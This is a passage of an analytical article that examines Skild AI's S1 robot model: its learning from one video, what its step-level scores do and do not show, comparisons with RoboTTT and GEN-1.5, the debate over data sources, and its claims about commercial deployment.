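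The policy learns to use the video only if the scene alone doesn't reveal the task. If every training scene with a mug and a shelf ends with the mug on the shelf, a network can learn to ignore v and react to the mug. But if the same scene appears with ten equally common tasks, a network that ignores v will pick the right one only one time in ten. Skild therefore credits the variety of its training tasks for S1's ability to learn from a prompt. Kirsch and colleagues found the same in image recognition, where networks memorised their training tasks until the number of tasks was large enough.

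Skild calls pretraining, which teaches the policy how to learn, the outer loop. It calls the policy's response to a new video demonstration the inner loop. RL² and LocoFormer have the same two loops, but their inner loop uses trial and error instead of a video.

Skild hasn't explained much of the engineering. A ten-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 18,000 frames, and it's unclear which of them S1 keeps or how it compresses them. Skild said in August that later posts would cover the training. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), published in September, added only that reinforcement learning comes after in-context learning in the company's plans, because a model pretrained on human data can't exceed human ability.

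### Potting a plant

Skild published a timeline for one evening's test:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:54 pm | The team receives its supplies: a plant, potting soil, a pot and a watering can |
| 9:16 pm | The scene is ready and recording starts |
| 9:22 pm | The team has one video of a person potting the plant, filmed from that person's viewpoint |
| 9:27 pm | S1 starts potting the plant |

The robot started 11 minutes after the recording did, and 33 minutes after the supplies arrived. Moving furniture and setting up took most of the evening. This is very fast compared with days of teleoperation and a training run. But the timeline ends when the robot starts, so it measures preparation time, not how well the robot did.

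Skild shows S1 doing three other tasks that were not in its training data: cooking pancakes, making pour-over coffee and assembling a kit. The four tasks involve dozens of steps, and the longest takes ten minutes. Some of the steps were also new, such as digging a hole in soil, pressing a paper filter into a funnel and flipping a pancake.

Several clips suggest that S1 follows the purpose of a demonstration more than its exact movements. In one, the person watered a plant with a watering can, and the robot, which had only a cup of water, used that. In another, the person filled a glass with juice, and the robot topped up a glass that was already nearly full. When a person dropped an egg too early and made a mess, S1 did the same step with a controlled movement. S1 also often retried after a mistake, including while assembling a skateboard wheel. But Skild doesn't say how often S1 behaved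 like this, and a policy that had seen many plants watered from cups in training might do the same without much understanding of the prompt.

### Video prompts compared with written ones

For its main experiment, Skild trained pairs of policies on between 1,000 and 100,000 hours of data. In each pair, one policy took a video as its prompt and the other took written language. Data, computing and architecture were the same, apart from the part that reads the prompt. Skild then tested them on two internal sets of tasks, one from the training data and one that was new. The tasks lasted four to eight minutes each, according to Kira (2026), in *Skild AI S1*, a post on a software company's blog that also gives the second row of this table:

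| Tasks | Training data | Video prompt | Written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1,000 hours | 43% | 53% |
| Seen in training | 100,000 hours | 96% | 89% |
| New | 100,000 hours | 66% | 9% |

The percentages are the share of steps done correctly, not of tasks completed.

A strength of this experiment is that it changes only the prompt, which removes most other explanations for the gap. With 1,000 hours of data, the written prompt did better on familiar tasks, a result that doesn't favour Skild. Skild's explanation is that a sentence is a compact label for a known task, while a video contains so much detail that a network with little training data can rely on the wrong parts. Van Weelie (2026), in *Skild AI launches S1*, reasonably concludes that written prompts are still a sensible choice for teams with modest amounts of data.

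The scores come from policies that Skild trained for this study on a filtered subset of its data. Deepak Pathak has said Skild has millions of hours of data in total, so the full S1 model may score above 66 percent. NVIDIA nevertheless attributes the figure to Skild's "S1 robot".

Skild gives three reasons for expecting video to work better than language. First, "fold the shirt" is ambiguous because there are many ways to do it, and a video picks one. Second, a network that has never flipped anything has no movement to connect with the word "flip", but a video shows how the spatula moves, which the network can relate to its own movements. Third, there may be no short instruction for a long task made of familiar steps in an unfamiliar order, while a video shows the order. Skild agrees that words are usually enough for a single familiar action, such as handing over a mug.

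Skild also measured how much fine-tuning the language-prompted policy needed to catch up, training it on between one and 2,000 teleoperated demonstrations of a new task. The policy reached 66 percent after about 380 demonstrations, a count Skild estimated by interpolation, and 86 percent after 2,000. NVIDIA says collecting 380 demonstrations takes 50 to 100 hours, or roughly eight to 16 minutes each. At that rate, 2,000 would take about 260 to 530 hours.

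A single video saves a lot of work if completing 66 percent of the steps is good enough, but fine-tuning can raise that to 86 percent. Mossalgue, in *Skild’s S1 aims to cut robot training time with a single video*, suggests combining the two by showing the robot a video, seeing where it fails and collecting data only for those parts. Skild hasn't reported what happens when it fine-tunes the video-prompted policy. That policy would start at 66 percent instead of 9, and might need far fewer than 2,000 demonstrations to reach 86.

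### Moving the objects

A task can be familiar and still look different on the day. Skild tested this with one task that it had trained on in a narrow range of conditions, using five levels of change:

| Level | Change |
|---|---|
| L1 | None |
| L2 | Every object shifted by 15 cm and turned by 30° |
| L3 | Every object shifted by 30 cm and turned by 45° |
| L4 | Other objects with the same use, at heights that differ by about 15 cm |
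| L5 | A layout that forces half of the movements onto the other arm |

In one test, the levels measured how far the scene was from the training data. Both policies handled small shifts, but at L5 the language-prompted policy lost up to three times as much performance as the video-prompted one. Skild explains that an operator can give the video-prompted policy a demonstration that suits the new layout. If that happened here, the video showed which arm to use, while the language-prompted policy had to infer it. The result would then show that a new video is useful, which is what matters to a customer, but not that the network itself handles change better.

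In the other test, Skild kept the training conditions fixed and changed the scene after recording the demonstration. The video-prompted policy performed well through L4, even with different objects, and got much worse only at L5. This is better evidence that the policy doesn't just copy positions from the video, since a copied path would miss an object that had moved by 30 centimetres. The result suggests that an operator can reuse a video when objects have moved on the table, but should record another when the job needs a different plan.

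### What 66 percent of steps means

If a robot drops the plant in the third step of twenty, it normally can't attempt the other seventeen. Skild wanted to grade every step, so after a failure a person fixed the problem and the robot continued. The score is the average success rate over all the steps.

This is a reasonable way to compare two policies. If both nearly always fail somewhere in a long task, their whole-task rates will both be close to zero, even if one does most of the work and the other does almost none. But a customer usually wants to know how often the robot finishes the job alone. If the steps were independent, the chance of that would be the product of their success rates:

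P(whole task) = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n

With 20 steps that all have the same success rate, this gives:

| Success per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 66% | 0.02% |
| 86% | 5% |
| 89% | 10% |
| 96% | 44% |

Under this assumption, the robot would fail more often than it succeeds, even at the 96 percent that Skild measured on familiar tasks. To finish nine jobs in ten, it would need to get about 99.5 percent of the steps right.

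These figures are illustrations, not estimates of what S1 can do, because real steps aren't independent. Failures tend to have common causes. If S1 misunderstands the video in 34 of 100 runs and gets every step wrong, but completes the other 66 runs perfectly, its per-step average and whole-task success rate are both 66 percent. If it instead always completes the same 13 of 20 steps and always fails the other seven, its per-step average is 65 percent, but it never finishes the task. A per-step average of 66 percent is therefore compatible with a whole-task rate anywhere from zero to 66 percent. For a 20-step task with a per-step average of 96 percent, the range is 20 to 96 percent.

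Human help makes the whole-task success rate even harder to estimate. Each repair gives the next step a better start than it would have had after a failure, which might have left soil all over the table. But a robot left alone might have fixed some of its own mistakes. Skild could get a good estimate of the whole-task rate from its existing recordings by counting the runs in which nobody had to step in.

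A similar robot test shows that a policy can earn most of the points and still rarely finish the task. *RoboTTT* (Jiang, Chebotar and colleagues, 2026) tested a pair of robot arms on assembling a toy called Gear Bot, a job with ten stages that takes about five minutes. Its policy earned 71 percent of the available points but completed the job in only two of ten runs. A competing policy earned 59 percent and never completed it.

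Pathak said S1 is "not quite" ready for people's homes, according to Wessling (2026) in *Skild AI unveils S1 flagship robot foundation model*.

### How fair the comparison was

The 9 percent for written prompts depends heavily on their wording, which Skild's post doesn't include. If the prompt for an eight-minute task was a short phrase like "pot the plant", the policy had to guess dozens of steps that the other policy could see in the video. A tougher test would compare video prompts with a list of steps given one at a time, or with a written instruction combined with pictures of the intended result, as in π0.7. The language-prompted policy was competent on familiar tasks, where it got 89 percent of the steps right. It may have failed on new ones because language can't convey a new movement, as Skild believes, or just because the instructions were too short.

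*RoboTTT* compares written and video prompts on a task in which robot arms put two or three electronic components on a board in a set order. There are about 80 possible arrangements, and the researchers trained on 20 of them and tested on others. When a written prompt specified the arrangement, the policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. When the prompt said only "assemble circuit" and a human video showed the arrangement, a version trained to use such videos succeeded in six of ten. Words therefore worked about as well as video, but this task is easy to describe in words because the parts have names and the movements were already familiar. Nobody has shown that a written prompt could work as well for flipping a pancake.

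It is also hard to judge how new Skild's "new" tasks were. Skild says they were absent from the pretraining data. Pathak told Wessling that after the robot flipped a pancake, the team searched all its data for flipping of any kind and found none. That's a good check, though its reliability depends on how the team searched. Even without examples of flipping, a model that has often slid a spatula under things and turned its wrist is closer to flipping a pancake than one that has done neither. For other tasks, such as assembling a kit, the individual steps may have been familiar and only their order new. Skild treats new movements and new combinations as separate abilities, but the 66 percent covers all the new tasks together. Separate scores would show whether S1 learns new movements or mostly puts familiar ones in a new order.

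Kira notes that Skild shows demonstrations by a person, by someone with a teleoperation rig and by a robot arm. A video of a similar robot arm would be much easier to follow than one of human hands. Skild doesn't say which kind it used in the study, so the 66 percent may not measure how well the model learns from people.

Van Weelie points out that Skild has published no trial counts, error bars, technical paper or comparison with another company's model. The missing error bars hardly matter for the main result, because a gap between 66 and 9 percent would be far too large to attribute to luck even with only 30 independent steps per policy. The smaller gaps are less certain. With 100 independent steps per policy, the difference between 53 and 43 percent would have a standard error of about seven points, so chance could easily explain it. Steps in the same run tend to succeed or fail together,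 which makes the uncertainty larger than the number of steps suggests.

The video probably helped a great deal on Skild's new tasks. The sevenfold advantage is specific to Skild's own tasks and written prompts, and a competing model given better instructions could well narrow it.

### A shorter task, with the method published

Skild says that earlier work on learning from a prompt mostly covered short tasks or tasks already in the training data, citing *RoboTTT* and a model from Generalist AI as examples. The idea dates back to at least 2024, when *In-Context Imitation Learning* described prompting a Franka arm with images and movements from teleoperated recordings of new tasks.

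*RoboTTT*, which comes from NVIDIA and two universities, is helpful for understanding S1 because its researchers explain how their policy remembers a video. They added a small network f to each layer of the part of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 that produces movements. At every moment t, the layer turns what it has just received into three lists of numbers, K_t, V_t and Q_t, and does two things:

W_t = W_{t−1} − η ∇_W ‖f_W(K_t) − V_t‖²

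O_t = f_{W_t}(Q_t)

The first line stores an association by slightly changing the small network's weights W, by an amount that depends on η, so that K_t leads to V_t. In the second line, the updated network takes the query Q_t and returns O_t. For example, while the video plays, W might store that a red light goes on the left, and the layer can retrieve this when the robot later reaches for a component. W has a fixed size, so a longer video doesn't slow the robot down.

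RoboTTT therefore changes some weights while it works, so it doesn't meet the strict definition of in-context learning. But the difference is smaller than it sounds, because W serves as a memory that resets to the same starting value before each run, and all the other weights stay fixed.

The researchers joined each human video to a robot recording of the same circuit and trained the network only on errors in the robot's movements. This meant the video could affect what the robot did without the network having to imitate the human hand. They used five to 20 human videos for each of the 20 training arrangements. In each video, a person built the circuit in front of the idle robot.

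RoboTTT succeeded in six of ten trials, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 percent. A version with a different kind of memory never succeeded and often picked the wrong parts or the wrong order. The result is still clearer than Skild's, because Jiang and colleagues counted only complete assemblies as successes and used the same written prompt for every arrangement, so only the video could identify the target. But the task takes about a minute, and the robot had already trained on six hours of circuit recordings, so only the arrangement was new. The five-minute Gear Bot assembly doesn't show that a video prompt can teach longer tasks, because the researchers had fine-tuned the policy on that job and didn't teach it by video.

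Their experiments also suggest why long tasks need a long memory. Some stages of an assembly look nearly the same, and policies given only the current image skipped stages or made the wrong movement. Lengthening the history used in pretraining from about half a minute to more than four minutes raised the average score on their three tasks from 43.9 to 71.5 percent. S1 has to track its position in videos of up to ten minutes, so it presumably needs a similarly long memory.

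The same memory let the robot learn from its own mistakes. The researchers collected 100 runs in which a person took over whenever the robot went wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning on these corrections raised scores by 13 percent on average for the two policies with long memories. When the policies also received the preceding mistakes as context, without being trained to imitate them, RoboTTT's score rose by 36 percent. If a drill missed its screw, for example, the robot lifted its arm, lined up the drill again and retried. Skild says S1 recovers from mistakes without data collected for that purpose, but hasn't measured how often.

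### Prompts of a few seconds

Generalist AI, a robotics company, published its results in the same month as Skild. *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 percent, on ten tasks such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. The company calls the tasks simple and short, and the success rates modest.

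GEN-1.5's standard prompts include both video and the movements themselves, recorded with handheld grippers or on the robot, so the model doesn't have to infer the movements from pictures. In some cases the robot also copied a person who did the task with bare hands in front of its cameras, but the 59 percent figure doesn't cover those cases.

Generalist trained its model on continuous stretches of activity from homes, warehouses and factories, and the model became able to use demonstrations without being trained to do so. One of Generalist's guesses is that this happened because physical work is repetitive. If someone packs one box after another, the last few seconds are a good guide to the next few, and a model that learns to continue such patterns may treat a prompt as one more repetition. Skild built its training around demonstrations. Comparing the two methods on the same data would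 show how much Skild's method adds.

The three results differ in most of the things that matter:

| | Skild AI, S1 | Jiang and colleagues, RoboTTT | Generalist AI, GEN-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Video | Video of a person at the robot's table | Sensor readings and movements |
| Length of the tested tasks | 4 to 8 minutes | About 1 minute | Short; prompts of 3 to 12 seconds |
| What was new | The task | The arrangement of familiar parts | Tasks chosen without regard to the training data |
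| Weights during use | Fixed | A small part changes | Fixed |
| Result | 66% of steps, with human help | 6 of 10 whole tasks | 59% of short tasks |

The scores for S1 and GEN-1.5 are more comparable than the task lengths suggest. If a task of four to eight minutes has 24 steps, each step takes 10 to 20 seconds, about as long as one of Generalist's whole tasks, so the two models may be similarly reliable at single actions. S1 can also follow a long sequence, and Generalist has only a small example of that. It put separate demonstrations of unzipping a pouch and taking out the money into one prompt, and the robot did both in a row, with movements in between that neither demonstration contained.

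Generalist also raised average success from 59 to 83 percent by updating the model's weights ten times, using five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations. Its tasks are much easier than Skild's, so this doesn't contradict the figure of 380 demonstrations, but it suggests that the figure depends on the task and the model. The ten updates changed the weights by less than 0.15 percent, and Generalist compares the process to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. Many tasks that are new only because nobody recorded them before may need only a similar reminder. To find out, researchers need to look for the closest match in the training data. Generalist did this for one fine-tuned task, sweeping a block into a bowl, by searching descriptions of almost 1.9 million scenes. It found nothing that closely resembled the way its robot used a dustpan to lift the block and tip it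 in.

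## Whether simulation, video and deployed robots can supply the missing data

S1 can learn a task from one video because it first trained on a very large amount of other data. Skild's plan for getting that data has four premises: a general robot model needs trillions of examples, teleoperation can't supply that many, simulation and human video can, and deployed robots will add the rest.

The first premise comes from the July 2025 post on the general-purpose robotic brain, in which Skild AI wrote that "scale does not mean million or billion examples" and called for trillions. The company bases this on its team's decade of research and cites no experiment that measures how many examples a robot needs. The post's only calculation is the footnote about 100 trillion trajectories. (A trajectory is the recording of one attempt at a task.)

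The footnote estimates that all of humanity would need years to collect 100 trillion trajectories, or about 12,500 per person. At ten recordings a day, that would take each person more than three years, but at one a minute for eight hours a day, it would take 26 days. The estimate is therefore right only if people record slowly or the trajectories are long, and the footnote gives neither a pace nor a length. Collecting them would still be impractical because hardly anyone owns a robot. A bigger problem is that the post doesn't explain why a robot would need 100 trillion trajectories.

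Skild's later results suggest that robots can do a good deal with far less data. The largest training set in Skild AI's August 2026 study was 100,000 hours, or six million episodes if each lasted a minute. The footnote's figure is about 17 million times larger. Trained on that 100,000-hour set, the video-prompted policy got 66 percent of the steps right on new tasks. Factories need much higher accuracy, and trillions of episodes may still be useful for reaching it, but robots can evidently generalize to some extent without them.

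### Trajectories, steps, tokens and hours

Part of the confusion comes from the word "example". Developers of language models usually count tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Roboticists have no such standard unit, and the same recordings can amount to millions or trillions of examples depending on what one counts:

| Unit | In one hour | In 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| One-minute trajectories | 60 | 6 million |
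| Camera images, at 30 a second | 108,000 | 10.8 billion |
| Control steps, at 50 a second | 180,000 | 18 billion |
| Image tokens, at 256 per image | 27.6 million | 2.8 trillion |

(The number of tokens per image varies between models, so the last row is only an illustration.)

If an example is a single control step, simulation can produce trillions of them. LocoFormer's thousand years of simulated practice, at 50 steps a second, come to about 1.6 trillion steps. But neighbouring steps are a fiftieth of a second apart and nearly identical, so they contain much less variety than the same number of separate attempts. NVIDIA writes on its customer page about Skild that AI systems need "billions of training samples". This figure could contradict Skild's trillions, or it could be the same amount of data counted in a different unit.

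If an example is a one-minute trajectory, all of YouTube would supply only 0.02 percent of Skild's 100 trillion examples, even if every minute showed someone doing something useful with their hands. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, or 18 billion minutes. LocoFormer's 1,000 years of simulation, or 526 million minutes, would supply even less. The footnote's standard is therefore no reason to prefer video or simulation to teleoperation, since they fall short of it too.

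NVIDIA's page also mentions "trillions of videos available online", which is probably much too high unless it counts very short clips. Dividing YouTube's 35,000 years of video among just one trillion videos would give each about a second, although other sites have video too.

Hours are the most useful of these units for comparing costs, but they don't measure what a robot can learn. The survey *Physical AI* explains that a labelled picture can identify a cup, a teleoperated demonstration can show how to scrub it, and a failed grasp followed by a correction can teach recovery. A thousand more hours of labelled pictures won't replace examples of failed grasps being corrected.

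### What teleoperation could supply

In the blog post *The One Nine Thesis*, Rintamaki puts the price of high-quality real-world robot data at $40 to $60 an hour, sometimes more than $100, and considers any company that relies only on such data unsustainable. At $50 an hour, a trillion one-minute trajectories would cost about $830 billion, so Skild's second premise is correct for trillions of trajectories.

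That claim isn't correct for the amount of data in Skild's own study. At the same price, 100,000 hours would cost $5 million, and 50 operators recording 2,000 hours each could finish in a year. Skild says it spends three dollars on quality control for every dollar on collection, which would bring the total to $20 million, or 1.4 percent of what it raised in January. These estimates leave out the cost of robots and failed recordings, but Skild could afford several times as much.

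Skild's objection that teleoperated recordings lack variety is stronger, since recordings from 50 workstations would show few rooms and objects however long they ran. Little robot data is publicly available, either. In September 2026 the newsletter Understanding AI reported that the largest openly available dataset of robots doing tasks, ABC-130K, has 3,500 hours.

### Two arguments for real robot data

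In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"*, Goldberg (2025) agrees with Skild that data is scarce but doubts that simulation and video can supply it. He estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. Reading 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, at 240 words a minute without a break would take about 90,000 years, which is close to his estimate. The largest robot dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, collected in under a year, and he writes that at that rate a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

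The comparison is rough, because nobody has shown that a robot needs as many hours of movement as a language model has hours of reading. The rate of collection has also risen quickly. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 used 2.7 years of teleoperation and 46 years of human video, and Skild's 100,000 hours come to 11 years. The gap is still enormous by Goldberg's measure, but it isn't a forecast.

His physical argument doesn't depend on that number. Simulation works well for flying, walking and backflips, he says, but manipulation involves changing contacts, small deformations and friction that varies with a surface's microscopic details. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. Video has a similar weakness, because software can't reliably recover precise 3D movements of fingers and objects from flat pictures.

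The point about video is right for a robot that copies a movement directly, but it understates the value of video for pretraining. Human video has improved robots' performance in many controlled experiments despite poor hand tracking, though nearly always in combination with robot data. Goldberg's position is also disputed. According to The Robot Report, a companion article by roboticists from MIT, Georgia Tech and ETH Zurich summarises a heated debate over whether the field should focus on more data or on conventional engineering.

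The other argument comes from Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence. His 2025 essay *Sporks of AGI* compares simulation, human video and handheld grippers, all substitutes for real robot data, to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either.

In the comments under the essay, readers restate its main argument, which is that substitute data helps only where what the model learns from it also holds for the real robot and the model applies it there. As models improve, they get better at distinguishing substitute data from real data and can learn a separate behaviour for each, so the substitute helps in fewer cases. Developers can hide the differences, for instance by painting a robot arm over a human one in a video, but this removes information the model could have used to generalize. On this view, substitute data is a useful supplement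 to real data but does not replace it well.

In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a September 2025 podcast interview, Levine compares a model to a trainee pilot. The trainee uses a flight simulator well because the trainee wants to fly a real plane and ignores whatever is peculiar to the simulator. A model given simulated and real data has no such goal and is just trained to do well on both. Levine expects models to make better use of simulation once they have a solid foundation of real experience. He also says that synthetic experience lets a system rehearse but adds no new information about the world.

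He made the same case about video in a 2026 interview, The Peterman Post's *Sergey Levine*, where he recommended starting with robot data and adding human video afterwards. He cited the π0.5 experiment in which video began to help only after varied robot pretraining. But *EgoScale* is evidence against making this a rule, since training on human video before any robot data improved its model a great deal.

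Commenters on Levine's essay raise two good objections. One points out that tennis players can build most of their skill in drills before they face strong opponents, so the question is how much real play they need. Another argues that for a robot with human-like hands, data from a robot with simple grippers may be a worse substitute than human video. Levine partly accepts the second objection. He told The Peterman Post that a new robot generally needs some data of its own to perform well, and that the aim is to reduce how much it needs.

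All the parties have a commercial interest here. Physical Intelligence has invested heavily in real robot data, Goldberg co-founded a company whose machines sort parcels, and Skild has promoted simulation. Levine seems right that a model needs some real robot data to make good use of other data, but no experiment has established how much it needs, or that the real data has to come first.

### How Skild's account changed

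Skild has moved some way towards its critics. In July 2025 it planned to pretrain on simulation and internet video and to use "targeted real-world data" only afterwards. Skild AI's press release of March 2026 describes the same order, with fine-tuning on small amounts of robot data at the end. By August the company was writing that "no single data source wins" and that betting on one was short-sighted. It rated four sources:

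| Source | Closeness to the robot's hardware | Diversity | Ease of collecting more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | High | Low | Low |
| Handheld grippers (UMI) | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Egocentric video | Low | High | High |
| Simulation | Moderate | Low | High |

Skild AI's September post on self-play lists "human videos, gloves, simulation, teleoperation" as S1's pretraining data, and the company says it has been scaling up all of them in-house. Teleoperation has therefore moved from the last stage of training to pretraining, which is roughly where Levine wants it.

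Simulation's low diversity rating is surprising, because Skild credits LocoFormer's adaptability to 100,000 different simulated bodies. The two statements are compatible if the rating refers to the diversity of tasks and scenes. A program can easily vary the length of a leg, but someone still has to build a simulated kitchen and specify what a robot should do there. The table also has a row for egocentric video but none for ordinary internet video, which Skild emphasised in 2025.

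Skild doesn't say how much data came from any of its sources. The 100,000 hours in its study could have been mostly teleoperation, mostly human video or an even mixture, so the results can't show which source made S1 work. Skild could find out by removing one source at a time and retraining, using the smaller datasets from the same study.

### Learning soccer in simulation

Skild's most recent evidence for simulation is a soccer player trained through self-play in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Skild rewarded the policy for scoring and matched it against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. In the first few simulated months the player could barely walk. After roughly 20 simulated years it could get up from a fall, and it later learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle.

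Training covered 140 simulated years, or about 220 billion control steps. It probably took much less real time, since 10,000 matches running in parallel at normal speed would simulate that much time in five days. Skild hasn't disclosed how many matches it ran or how much computing it used.

Skild then ran the policy on a real humanoid, the Unitree G1. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that the robot can play against a person or another robot. Balance, running, kicking and recovery therefore carried over to the hardware well enough for a match. Skild hasn't published scores, the number of matches or the number of falls, so it is unknown how well the robot plays. Google DeepMind had already published work in 2024 in which miniature humanoids learned one-on-one soccer in simulation and then played it on real hardware.

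Before self-play, the robot's policy practised kicking and dribbling at various speeds and in various directions, according to Humanoids Daily. Each drill had its own reward and a human reference to follow. Skild's statement that it gave the model "a single objective: score" applies only to self-play.

Drills like these solve a common problem with trial and error, which is that success can be too rare to learn from. Goals, for example, are rare when neither player can kick. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. Rewarding only success didn't work, because a robot that moves at random almost never succeeds. With extra rewards for partial progress, the robot learned in 50 hours but used an awkward technique. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed about six hours and hammered better.

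S1's contribution is less clear. Skild presents the result as evidence that "a strong base model like S1" can improve through self-play, but a player that could barely walk in its first months doesn't seem to have started with much skill at moving. Comparing the player with a policy trained from scratch on the same drills and matches would show whether the base model helped.

Soccer is also a forgiving test of simulated contact. The foot touches the ball only briefly, and if the ball rolls ten centimetres away from where the simulator predicted, the robot can run after it. A robot pushing a connector into a socket must control continuous contact to within a fraction of a millimetre, and a mistake may bend a pin.

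Simulation can teach some manipulation. The Allen Institute for AI generated 5,704 hours of simulated robot data in 94,200 environments, and a real robot trained on it could do simple jobs such as putting an apple on a plate. But the data covered only rigid and hinged objects, and the researchers described insertion, cloth, rope, food and liquids as open problems. Pathak told Understanding AI that a model trained on enough varied simulations will also learn to adapt to real situations. Most of the experts the newsletter interviewed were less optimistic.

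Better simulators may narrow the gap. NVIDIA wrote in September 2026 that it and Skild were developing software to calculate how robots touch, grip and manipulate solid objects, and would soon release it. Their ongoing work suggests that existing simulators aren't yet good enough for some of the jobs Skild wants to automate.

### Robots at work

The fourth premise is that deployed robots will supply data while they earn money. Pathak acknowledges a "chicken-and-egg problem", because robots have to be useful before anyone deploys them, and making them useful takes a lot of data. By September 2026, Skild's software was useful enough for customers to deploy. Skild AI's *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* reports a revenue run rate of $100 million and more than 60 paying customers, ten months after the company's first commercial deployment. Popa reports that the software was running on hundreds of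 robots, and that Skild had eight customers earlier in the year.

*The "GPT moment" for robots is already here* (Tutova, 2026) reports that Skild earned roughly $30 million in under six months of 2025. But Skild's commercial deployments began ten months before the September announcement, in November 2025, leaving only about seven weeks of the year. If Skild had billed $30 million in those weeks, its run rate would have been above $200 million, twice what it announced later. The $30 million was therefore probably an annualized figure too, or included payments from before the first deployment.

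A run rate of $100 million from fewer than 1,000 robots also works out to more than $100,000 per robot a year, although NVIDIA says Skild's software runs on machines costing $4,000 to $15,000. Customers may be paying for hardware, installation or engineering as well as software. Skild says mobility accounts for 10 percent of revenue and a line called Fetch solutions for 4 percent, but it doesn't break down the rest.

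The best-documented job is the assembly of NVIDIA's Blackwell computers, which Skild is automating with NVIDIA and the manufacturer Foxconn. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot installs a busbar (a metal power connector) and a limit block, then fastens 16 screws. Gupta, quoted in Crow (2026), *Skild AI plans 2027 rollout for S1 general-purpose robot brain*, says Skild's earlier model took three days of data collection to reach 95 percent accuracy at NVIDIA's factory. He says S1 needed three hours of data, and accuracy has since risen to 98.9 percent.

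Gupta didn't specify whether 98.9 percent is the share of complete assemblies or of individual screws. If it is the share of assemblies, only one in 91 would fail, which is impressive. If it is the share of screws, and failures are independent, all 16 would go in correctly 84 percent of the time. Gupta also didn't say how fast the robot works, and Skild itself points out that a robot with 99.9 percent accuracy is useless on an assembly line if it is ten times too slow.

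The three hours also show that production work takes more than a video prompt. Skild writes in its September post that some applications need further training to reach the necessary speed and reliability. Similarly, its robot took a week to cook its first egg, and two more months to do it reliably with different eggs and set-ups.

NVIDIA's customer page also reports "60%–80% task performance within hours of data collection". The page links this figure to humanoids tested in Pittsburgh but doesn't give the task, the number of trials or the exact hours. It's also unclear whether "task performance" means completed tasks or partial progress. At best, the figure shows that Skild's model learns quickly from data collected for the job at hand. It doesn't measure whether data from earlier customers helped.

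### Whether S1 is already in use

Skild wrote in August 2026 that S1 was "already at work with our commercial partners". Crow reported three weeks later that Skild planned to deploy it by 2027, citing Gupta, who said it should be ready to install the following year.

The September post explains most of the difference. Skild was "piloting" robots with S1 in commercial kitchens with the Japanese company Mitsui, and "working towards deploying" it at Sumitomo Wiring Systems, which makes cable assemblies. Gupta also said Skild had tested S1 with customers, and named the NVIDIA factory as the best example. S1 was most likely running in trials at a few customers' sites, with general installation to follow in 2027. "At work" is a fair description of a trial, but many readers would take it to mean more than that.

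Most of the $100 million therefore came from other Skild software. Skild announced the figure about two weeks after S1's release, so the revenue shows that customers will pay for its robots but provides very little evidence about S1.

### What would show that the flywheel works

If 500 deployed robots worked 16 hours a day, 300 days a year, they would record 2.4 million hours of data annually, 24 times the largest dataset in Skild's S1 study. But NVIDIA writes that Skild can use experience from deployments only "where customer agreements permit", and a manufacturer may not want recordings of its production line to improve a competitor's robots.

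Most of those hours would also be repetitive. Levine gives the example of a car-welding robot, which would at most become a better welder after a million more welds a month. Goldberg's company, Ambi Robotics, has collected 22 years of data by sorting more than 100 million parcels, or about seven seconds per parcel. That is far more than the one-year dataset behind his estimate of a 100,000-year gap, but data from sorting parcels is unlikely to teach a robot to cook.

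Skild accepts that this objection holds for a single job. It writes that thousands more recordings of a robot opening the same bottle cap may add little if the robot already opens the cap reliably. Its answer is to combine data from many specialised robots in the general model, which then becomes a better starting point for the next customer. This is plausible because varied data has helped in most of the experiments on new tasks. But 60 customers may not provide enough variety, especially if many of them want robots for similar work.

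Deployed robots have supplied useful training data before, but for a narrower range of jobs. Goldberg says that data from parcel sorting helped Ambi develop robots that stack parcels, and that Waymo has used driving data from its taxis in a similar way. Both companies started with one kind of job and expanded to related ones, and both combined learning with conventional methods such as motion planning. Skild claims transfer between jobs and machines that are much less similar.

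Skild expects each new deployment to need less specialisation than the last. It could support this by publishing how many hours of data each successive customer's robot needed to reach, say, 95 percent. The drop from three days to three hours at NVIDIA's factory looks like a first result of this kind, but Skild changed the model in between. S1 may also have trained on data from the same factory, in which case the improvement would not have come from other customers.

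A controlled test would leave one customer out. Skild could take a saved copy of S1 and train it further on data from every customer except a kitchen, for example. A second copy would get the same amount of extra training on more human video and teleoperation. Both would then do the same job in the kitchen, with the same robot and the same video prompt. With S for the share of jobs completed without help, the flywheel's contribution is

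gain = S(S1 + other customers' data) − S(S1 + other new data)

The second copy is needed because almost any additional training might help. Repeating the test with data from 5, 20 and 60 customers would show whether the gain grows as Skild expands, as it must for a flywheel.

Such a test needs many runs when success rates are close to 100 percent. Telling 98.9 percent from 99.4 percent with reasonable confidence would take about 5,000 runs of each version. That would be a serious burden in a laboratory, but one factory robot doing a five-minute job around the clock would complete 5,000 runs in 18 days. Skild has the robots to run this test but doesn't appear to have published a result.
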